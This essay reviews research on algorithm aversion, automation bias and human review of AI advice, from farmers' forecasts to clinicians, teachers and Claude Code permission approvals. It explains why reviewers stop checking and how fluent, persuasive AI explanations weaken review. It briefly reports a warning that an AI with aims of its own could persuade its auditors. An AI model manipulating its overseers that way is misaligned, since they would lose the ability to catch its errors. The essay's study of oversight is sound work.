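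Feedback seems to help most when it also shows how the alternative performed. An adviser that makes ten errors in a hundred forecasts looks better once people learn that the human made twenty. But comparison doesn't always work, since some of Dietvorst's participants saw both records and still avoided the better forecaster. People may need more repetition than a single session allows to learn which adviser is better.

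People can also trust algorithms too much. In another experiment that Irlenbusch covers, Chevrier and colleagues found that participants followed deficient advice more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. Diecidue and colleagues found that people adjusted too little when the probability that a machine's predictions were accurate changed. That would lead people to trust good machines too little and bad ones too much.

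### What German wheat farmers wanted from an AI adviser

Most of this research used students or online volunteers. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed a representative sample of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024 about advice on spraying wheat with fungicide.

Farmers completed the survey's two parts in random order. In one part, they used a seven-point scale to rate statements about how well they expected an AI tool to perform, how much effort it would take, what other people thought of it and whether they intended to use it. Another 16 statements measured anxiety about AI.

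The other part was an experiment on willingness to pay, in which farmers read about two sources of fungicide advice, a human adviser and an AI tool. The researchers told them that both needed the same data and took the same time, and that only the source of the analysis differed. Each farmer then saw three pairs of track records, with values of 85%, 90% or 95%, and used a slider to show how much they would pay for each source. A record of 90% meant that following the advice had given a better economic result than the farmer's previous management in nine cases out of ten.

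Farmers who were more anxious about AI had less intention to use the tool at the same expected performance, and offered less for it relative to the human at the same track record. The estimated effect on intention was uncertain, with an interval from a large effect to zero, while the effect on payment was estimated much more precisely. However, the model estimated each farmer's anxiety partly from their payment choices, so the close link between anxiety and payment is weaker evidence than it looks that anxiety caused the low offers. Even farmers with neutral feelings about AI were rather sceptical of the tool.

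A later paper on the survey, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (2025), reports that for most farmers, the AI tool had to outperform the human adviser by 11–30% to be worth as much to them. When the two performed equally well, the tool had to be 21–56% cheaper before farmers preferred it. So if a farmer would pay €10 per hectare for the human's advice, equally good AI advice would have to cost between €4.40 and €7.90.

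The track records ran only from 85% to 95%, so no farmer saw a gap of more than ten percentage points. Most of the 11–30% range in the performance figures must therefore come from extending the fitted relationship beyond the choices that farmers made. No real tool could reach the top of that range either. If the human adviser succeeds 85% of the time, even a perfect tool would be only 15 percentage points better, or about 18% in relative terms. For some farmers, then, no track record would be good enough, and only a lower price would make the tool attractive.

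It isn't clear that this preference is a bias. Most of the farmers reported good or excellent experiences with their human adviser over the previous five years, and rather bad experiences with older decision support software. A farmer who has been disappointed by software may not believe a 95% track record stated in a survey. Massfeller and colleagues also suggest that farmers may worry about damaging a long relationship with their adviser. The survey held the data and the waiting time equal, but farmers may still have considered what else their adviser does for them.

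Massfeller and colleagues acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical. Stated preferences are useful for comparing options that people can't yet buy, and because the researchers varied the track records at random, differences in how farmers responded to them are informative. But nobody paid anything, so the stated amounts may be too high or too low. The answers also don't show whether farmers would follow the tool's advice, or how they would feel about it after a season in which it worked.

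Experiments can measure aversion more cleanly by attaching real money to the choice. In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz et al. (2026) offered participants a 60% chance of a reward if they followed an expert and a 70% chance if they followed an algorithm, so anyone who chose the expert gave up ten cents on average. This choice is still very different from a decision about a wheat crop.

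### A monsoon forecast in Telangana

Field experiments can show what farmers do with a forecast when their own crops are at stake. In Telangana, India, farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon means a longer and better season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to a control group.

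The forecast came about 40 days before the rains. The researchers told farmers that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the past ten. They worked with an agricultural research institute that farmers in the region knew well. Before and after the forecast, they measured farmers' beliefs by asking each one to spread ten beans across the local calendar according to when the rains might start.

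More than 85% of the farmers took the forecast, although on average they were willing to pay only $1.08 for it. Burlig and colleagues warn that this price may understate the forecast's value, because a farmer might hope to hear it from a neighbour for free. But they found no sign that the forecast changed the beliefs of other farmers in the same villages. This is a little surprising, because J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* reports that most farmers there rely on other farmers for weather information.

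Farmers' beliefs in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the actual date than those in the control villages. The average gap shrank from about ten days to about seven. That corresponds to a weight of advice of roughly 0.25, or 0.3 counting only the farmers who took the forecast.

The farmers probably should have moved further toward the forecast. Their own expectations had a standard deviation of about 13 days. If the forecast's errors follow a bell curve and 74% of them are under a week, their standard deviation is about six days. By Bayes's rule, a farmer who fully believed the stated record would have moved about four fifths of the way to the forecast. This calculation is rough, and careless placing of the beans would make farmers look less responsive than they were. Still, it suggests that they treated the forecast as much less accurate than the researchers said it was, which is reasonable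 when a claim comes from a stranger and is in its first year.

That year the forecast was for an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one and good news for those who had expected a late one:

| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon (bad news) | Down 22% | Down 9%, but not clearly different from zero | 31% less likely to add a crop |
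| Average monsoon (no news) | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late monsoon (good news) | Up 21% | Up 31% | 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop |

The changes nearly cancelled out when averaged over all farmers, so anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

The farmers who got bad news acted on it and planted about half a hectare less. It is hard to say whether this helped them. Their farm profits were about $400 lower than those of similar farmers in the control group, though the estimate is imprecise, so on farm profits alone they might have done better to ignore an accurate forecast. They did better than those farmers on a broader index of consumption, assets and savings, perhaps because some of them put more into other businesses. Their mental health was somewhat worse, possibly because the bad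 news was stressful.

Farmers who got good news planted more, but then floods hit the region in July. In the full sample, they earned no more than the control group. Among farmers who escaped flood losses, those who got good news produced 57% more than similar farmers in the control group.

Trust in the forecast rose substantially over the season, even though farmers who judged it by the year's profits could easily have decided it was useless. Afterwards, farmers who suffered flood losses rated their trust at an average of 7.1 on a ten-point scale, and the others averaged 6.8. They seem to have understood that the forecast predicted when the rains would start, not whether there would be floods.

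This helps explain why farmers in the same part of India could struggle to learn about seeds but learn quickly about a forecast. Everyone could see that the rains began when forecast, but a seed's quality shows up only in the yield, which also depends on everything else that affected the crop. People can learn much more from advice that includes a prediction they can check than from a recommendation alone.

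Farmers also seem able to learn over longer periods how accurate forecasts are. Rosenzweig and Udry, in *Forecasting Profitability*, found that Indian farmers responded more strongly to monsoon forecasts in areas where these were more accurate, and not at all where they had no predictive skill. This is close to calibrated trust, and better than we would expect from farmers who can check only one monsoon season a year, perhaps because families and villages remember more seasons than any one farmer has seen.

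The Telangana trial doesn't show what happens when a new forecast fails. If the forecast is right in 74% of years, a farmer who uses it for three years has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The question is more pressing now that such forecasts reach far more people, because a wrong forecast could disappoint many of them at once. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, about 38 million farmers in 13 states received AI-driven forecasts by text message in 2025.

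Accuracy alone won't make such a message worth reading. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) argues that developers should compare a forecast with what farmers already expect, including what they can infer from the rains not having started yet. If the forecast doesn't improve on those expectations, nobody should send it. A message that tells farmers what they already know does them little harm the first time, but it gives them a reason not to open the next one.

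### When most alarms are false

Farmers who plant after a false alarm of the monsoon may lose the crop if the seeds germinate long before enough rain arrives. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) suggests that farmers without savings might therefore plant only when the forecast gives a very high probability that the monsoon will arrive.

False alarms make up a much larger share of all alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose hospital software checks 10,000 prescriptions. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones, but also 5% of the safe ones.

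| Dangerous prescriptions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 98% |

The software is equally good in every row, but the number of safe prescriptions it can wrongly flag changes. When 100 prescriptions are dangerous, a doctor who reads ten alerts has nearly a one in five chance of finding that all ten are false.

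The eleventh alert still has a 15% chance of being right, so it is well worth checking if that takes a minute and a mistake could kill someone. The case for checking is weaker in the last row, where fewer than 2% of alerts are right and the doctor would read more than 50 to find one real problem.

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians treating outpatients overrode 53% of about 157,000 medication alerts. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and judged about half to be appropriate.

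The average combines very different rates for different kinds of alert. Nanji and colleagues judged 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts to be appropriate, but only 12% of the overrides of alerts about patients' kidney function. Yet clinicians overrode both kinds nearly 80% of the time. They may have learned from the many useless alerts to dismiss the useful ones too. The study doesn't prove this, since kidney alerts may also be harder to act on. But similar override rates are what we would expect if people learn how far to trust the whole system instead of each kind of alert.

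### Noisy advisers and quiet ones

A clinician who dismisses a good alert and an official who approves a bad recommendation may be learning in the same way, since each judges the adviser by the mistakes they find out about.

Clinicians notice frequent false alerts because each one interrupts them. They soon stop reading the alerts, and then learn almost nothing more about how accurate they are. If the hospital halved the number of false alerts, a clinician who dismisses them unread might not notice for months. Similarly, a grower who stops opening a forecast after a bad season might not notice if it improves.

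An adviser's mistakes are easy to miss when nobody reports them. Suppose an official approves 200 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and learns of only one, when the claimant appeals. The system's error rate is 5%, but the official has seen a rate of only 0.5%. Even an official who checked every case thoroughly would need many cases to be sure that the error rate was low. If the true rate were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases.

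Most officials don't check every case thoroughly, and they check less as their confidence grows. They then find fewer errors, which looks like a good reason to check even less.

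## Why reviewers approve advice without checking it

An official who approves recommendations without reading them may be deferring to the machine, or may have correctly concluded that reading them isn't worth the time.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making if

error rate × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of an AI system's recommendations are wrong, checking catches 70% of the errors, each error caught avoids a $500 loss, and each check takes $10 worth of an official's time. A check then gains an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $500, or $7, which is $3 less than it costs. An official who considers only these amounts will stop checking.

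A check breaks even at an error rate of 10/(0.7 × 500), or 2.9%. The table shows what happens as the system improves, if the official checks everything while the error rate is above 2.9% and nothing once it falls below.

| AI error rate | Average gain from a $10 check | Does the official check? | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $35.00 | Yes | 30 |
| 4% | $14.00 | Yes | 12 |
| 2% | $7.00 | No | 20 |
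| 1% | $3.50 | No | 10 |

When the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the number of wrong decisions rises from 12 to 20, because the official stops checking and no longer catches any errors. The official's choice still saves money. At 4%, checking and the remaining errors cost $16 per case, while at 2% the unchecked errors cost $10. But an organisation that has promised claimants a person will examine every case is breaking that promise.

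Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who can choose how long to check. Let q be the error rate and κ the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The chance of missing an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). Repairing an error costs R minutes, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later on. The reviewer minimises

V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) c

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives

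e^(−V/κ) = κ / (q(c − R))

Multiplying both sides by q gives the share of all cases in which an error gets through, which is κ/(c − R). The error rate cancels out. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, errors get through in 0.85% of cases, whether the system is wrong 2% of the time or 20%. A more accurate system saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the final decisions until its error rate falls below 0.85%, when the reviewer stops checking.

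In the table, an improvement could make the results worse because the official had to do a full check or none. In Lijo's model, the reviewer can reduce checking gradually. Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written company briefs, and the AI reviewer behaved in a way that was closer to all or nothing. When Lijo told it that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test shows how much a reviewer's belief about the error rate can matter, though it isn't evidence about people.

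In Lijo's example, underestimating a very unreliable system's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times better than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, counting the later consequences of errors, while one who thinks it is ten times worse loses 7. Someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.85%, the level below which checking is unnecessary.

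A more accurate system may also make each check less effective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the official's chance of finding an error dropped from 70% to 50% as the error rate fell from 2% to 1%, the average gain from a check would fall from $7 to $2.50.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Benefits officials who approve a wrong refusal usually lose nothing unless the claimant appeals and a supervisor blames them, while growers who don't question a bad forecast lose part of their crop.

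Suppose a wrong refusal costs the claimant $5,000. At a 2% error rate, a check that finds 70% of errors is now worth $70 on average, seven times its cost. But if the official feels only 5% of the loss, through complaints and reprimands, the check is worth $3.50 to the official and still costs $10 of effort. The official would check only if the error rate rose above 5.7%. Officials who care about claimants feel more than 5% of the loss, which is one reason review works as well as it does.

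An employer could make up the difference by paying officials for each error they find. At a 2% error rate, the bonus would have to be at least 10/(0.02 × 0.7), or $714. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, the bonus would have to be $7,143. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that reaches the same general conclusion, that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

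Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some were aware of this as they did it, and one said the problem was discipline, not awareness.

### What a doubt is worth

Reviewers can also save effort by checking only the cases that bother them. Suppose the official doubts 70% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong, and the official doubts 14 of those along with 196 of the 980 that are right. Only about 7% of the 210 cases the official doubts are wrong.

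The doubt is informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, but it raises the odds that a recommendation is wrong only from 1:49 to 1:14. An official who overrode every doubtful recommendation would correct 14 wrong decisions and overturn 196 right ones. That makes sense only if approving a wrong recommendation does more than 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be the case when an AI system proposes a command that could delete a company's database, because refusing a harmless command causes only a short delay.

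A further check is much easier to justify in doubtful cases. If it finds 70% of the errors there too, it is worth 0.067 × 0.7 × $500, or about $23 per case, which is more than its $10 cost. In the 790 cases that raise no doubt, it is worth less than $3 per case. Checking only the doubtful cases costs $2,100 and saves about $4,900, while checking everything costs $10,000 and saves $7,000.

If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the official should then override when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. That requires the check to turn up evidence with a likelihood ratio above 14. Suppose the official finds a payslip that contradicts the software's figure, and such payslips turn up in 60% of wrong cases and 2% of right ones. The likelihood ratio is 30, and the probability that the recommendation is wrong rises to 68%.

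This calculation works only if the official's original doubt didn't come from the same payslip. Otherwise the official counts the same evidence twice. Radiologists seem to make a related mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists treated an AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both may reflect the same features of a scan. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

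An official who follows up every doubt will find nothing wrong at least 14 times out of 15. Catching the occasional error more than justifies the effort, but the official may still start to dismiss doubts, as clinicians dismiss alerts.

### Automation bias

The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, because people also accept wrong advice when the evidence against it is in front of them. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead to errors of commission, such as refusing a claim because the software recommended it even though the file contradicts the recommendation, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a suspicious claim because the software didn't flag it.

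In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that automation bias depends not only on trust and attention but also on factors such as professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort of verification. Earlier reviews they discuss found that people over-rely more when they are mentally overloaded or when the output is hard to verify, and that greater accuracy can make over-reliance worse by increasing trust. These findings largely fit the idea that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, so some of what researchers call bias may be a sensible saving of effort. The review helps explain how over-reliance arises, but it can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance, because Romeo and Conti selected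 studies of automation bias or over-reliance.

One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from an answer they have already seen and adjust it too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Anchoring could explain this, but so could trust in a product with a perfect record so far.

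Reviewers also tend to become less vigilant as successes accumulate. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work at first and then deciding to let it get on with the job. Another said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available tests didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many did check the code, but their checks were too generic to expose the defect, or they saw evidence of it and misread it. A reviewer can therefore spend time on a case and sincerely report having examined it, yet have almost no chance of finding the error.

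Fluent writing may add to this false confidence. A person's clear, well-organised explanation is some evidence that they understand the subject, but a language model can write just as well when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence from an experiment in which 101 American radiologists saw diagnoses from GPT-4 in different formats. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25–31% of cases when they saw a plain answer. When they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, they gave the model's top diagnosis in 63–80% of cases. The amount of polished text can't fully explain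 the difference, because radiologists followed wrong advice only 30% of the time when they saw a step-by-step explanation nearly as long as the list. The list may have seemed more trustworthy because it resembled the way physicians normally set out alternatives. The model also made mistakes on different cases in different formats, and some may have been harder to spot.

People may also defer to a machine without thinking especially highly of it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and judged the drug more effective for those patients. They did so regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was or how they felt about AI in general. The classification seems to have affected both what they did and how they interpreted the results, which would make it hard for them to discover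 the mistake from experience.

### Harsh marks from a machine

To isolate the effect of deference, researchers need to show people the same mistake and vary only who seems to have made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Every teacher saw the same student work with a deliberately wrong mark, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly told them that the mark came from another teacher or from an AI system. The teachers could then revise it.

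Teachers corrected lenient marks at similar rates whether they thought a colleague or an AI had given them, but they were less likely to correct a harsh mark if they thought it came from AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the AI label increased the unfairness left in the marks by 22%. This is a relative increase, not the share of errors that teachers missed. If they left a student five marks short after a colleague's error, they would have left the student about six marks short after the same error by an AI.

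If teachers had simply deferred to AI, they would also have left more of its lenient errors uncorrected. Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence but give it less benefit of the doubt when it is lenient. This fits the results, but the experiment varied the label and the direction of the error and didn't test the teachers' reasons.

In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. A manager who picks reviewers because they are confident with technology or say they distrust AI could therefore still end up with reviewers who accept its mistakes.

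In a benefits office, the equivalent of a harsh mark is a wrongly refused claim. The finding from schools may not apply there, but if it does, officials will be worst at catching the errors that hurt claimants most.

### Physicians using language models

Trials with physicians show both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

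Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If all of it arose in the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the AI.

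The comparison group had correct AI advice, so the 28-point gap doesn't show how much worse the physicians did with bad advice than they would have done alone. If physicians scored 75% on a case without help, 90% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice, the trial would show a 28-point gap, but the wrong advice would have lowered their score by only 13 points. The other 15 points would be the benefit they missed by not getting correct advice.

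A trial with an unassisted group can separate physicians who adopt an AI's mistake from those who would have made it anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of cases where they could see it and 38.8% where they couldn't. Much of the apparent over-reliance was therefore physicians making the same mistake as the AI on their own. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the physician listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One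 of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Physicians in another trial were more inclined to reject good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. The AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Of 69 initially correct answers, only one became wrong after the physician saw a wrong suggestion. But physicians corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers that GPT-5's suggestion could have corrected. Accuracy was 57.5% in the group with AI, 37.2% in the group without it, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

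Answering first may have anchored the physicians on their own diagnoses. That would protect them from wrong advice and make them slower to accept correct advice. The trial can't confirm this, because no group saw the suggestion before answering.

In the Pakistani trial, half of the treatment group's recommendations contained errors, and in the mammogram experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong. Checking would have been well worth the effort at those rates, but the physicians didn't know them. Someone who has found an AI tool right 98% of the time may reasonably bring the habits learned from it into an experiment, where they work badly. The experiments are good evidence that professionals often fail to notice wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does in ordinary practice, where errors may be much rarer.

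There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who hadn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was little sign that physicians were copying the chatbot. But the notes would also have looked alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if it mostly wrote what they would have written anyway.

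### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

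As with Brook and Cole, who had the same override rate, we can't tell from the approval rate alone how carefully users review requests. The 3% they reject could include every dangerous command or be a random selection. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect a better agent, less careful users or a different mix of requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they are willing to say no. A plan is easier to read than a command, comes up less often and affects more of the work. But many of those rejections may only mean the user wanted something different, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people are better at finding errors in plans than in commands.

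Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

If the testers refused ordinary requests about 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, they were 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. Their refusals therefore carried some information, but their review gave little protection because they approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

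The testers may have been less careful than real users because a deleted file in a test environment would not have harmed them. The checking inequality predicts that people in that position won't look closely. The drop over a session is consistent with falling vigilance, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and even twice the testers' 13.6% catch rate would be poor.

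Many users also avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched permission checks off or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users resemble the farmers who stopped opening a forecast, but the agent keeps acting without their review.

### When the adviser can argue

A reviewer's approval seems to be better evidence that a recommendation is right when the reviewer has read it and considered the reasons than when they clicked without looking. How much better depends on whether reviewers are less likely to agree with wrong recommendations than with right ones.

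*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, elite competitive debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. AI also increased donations to Save the Children, relative to the neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

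The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, listeners were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up.

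The effect on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. This decline matters for elections, but a reviewer usually decides within minutes of reading the argument.

Suppose a reviewer agrees with 95% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. The reviewer is then about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a right recommendation as with a wrong one. If more persuasive explanations raised these rates to 98% and 90%, the ratio would fall to 1.09. The reviewer would be more convinced than before, but for a system that is right 98% of the time, their agreement would raise the probability that a recommendation is right only to 98.2%.

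In the study of political conversations, the researchers told the AI to persuade, and the people it talked to had no file of evidence to consult. An official reviewing a benefits claim does have a file, and the software recommending a decision may not have been told to persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues warn, however, that an AI system with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Even without such aims, a language model can give a convincing reason for a wrong figure as easily as for a right one, so an official who doubts a figure would do better to check the payslip than to ask the software to justify it.

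## Which changes to advice and review have been shown to work

An official who doubts a figure can check the payslip, but finding the right one in a long file may take a while. Designers have tried to make review easier or more careful by changing what reviewers see, when they see it and how many cases they get. Reviewers who start to reject more wrong advice may also reject more right advice, so an increase in rejected wrong advice isn't enough to show that a change works.

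### Explanations

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations often made more accurate decisions. This seemed to support the idea that explanations help people catch bad advice, as when an official notices that software's reason for refusing a claim makes no sense. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were, and would have done better alone than the people did with its help. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87%.

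When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. Suppose an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to accept right and wrong recommendations alike on a yes-or-no question. If the AI is right 87% of the time, they gain 4.35 correct decisions per 100 and lose 0.65, so their accuracy rises by 3.7 percentage points.

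Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. More than 1,600 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people with the recommendation and score 89%. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

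Explanations, even those written by a person, did not clearly improve people's performance on any of the tasks. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer made people do worse on the beer reviews and the logic questions. It seemed to help them on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could already see the AI's mistakes there.

An explanation can help more if it makes the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) by asking online participants which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

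In small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but didn't help, because following them took so much effort. In a small follow-up, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed the wrong advice. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, as we would expect if they weigh the effort of checking against the reward.

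For a benefits official, the equivalent of the drawn path might be a link to the payslip line from which the software took its figure. If the link cut the cost of a check from $10 to $2, the check in the earlier example would be worth making at error rates down to 0.6%, instead of 2.9%. A fluent paragraph on why the claimant's income seems too high is more like the written directions. The drawn path always exposed the mistake in the maze, but a link may not expose every mistake in a claim. An official who checks only the linked line won't find a second payslip that the software never read.

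Explanations may also make a system seem more competent than it is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was right only half the time. About half the participants saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Participants who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Among participants with similar levels of both attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches.

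Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency has competing effects. This is plausible, but the experiment is rather weak evidence that explanations cause harm. Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so following its advice may have raised their ratings. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which accounts for about 1% of the variation and could easily be due to chance.

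### Confidence scores

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide which recommendations to doubt. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the system is right, for example if it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Bansal and colleagues corrected their model's scores before showing them to participants because the raw scores were poorly calibrated. Participants did well with the corrected scores, but no group saw recommendations without scores, so we can't tell how much the scores contributed.

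In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

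Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the confidence label was helpful, but by only two when it was misleading. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer led more people to give up a right one. A low-confidence label on a right answer also hurt accuracy a lot, because people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it.

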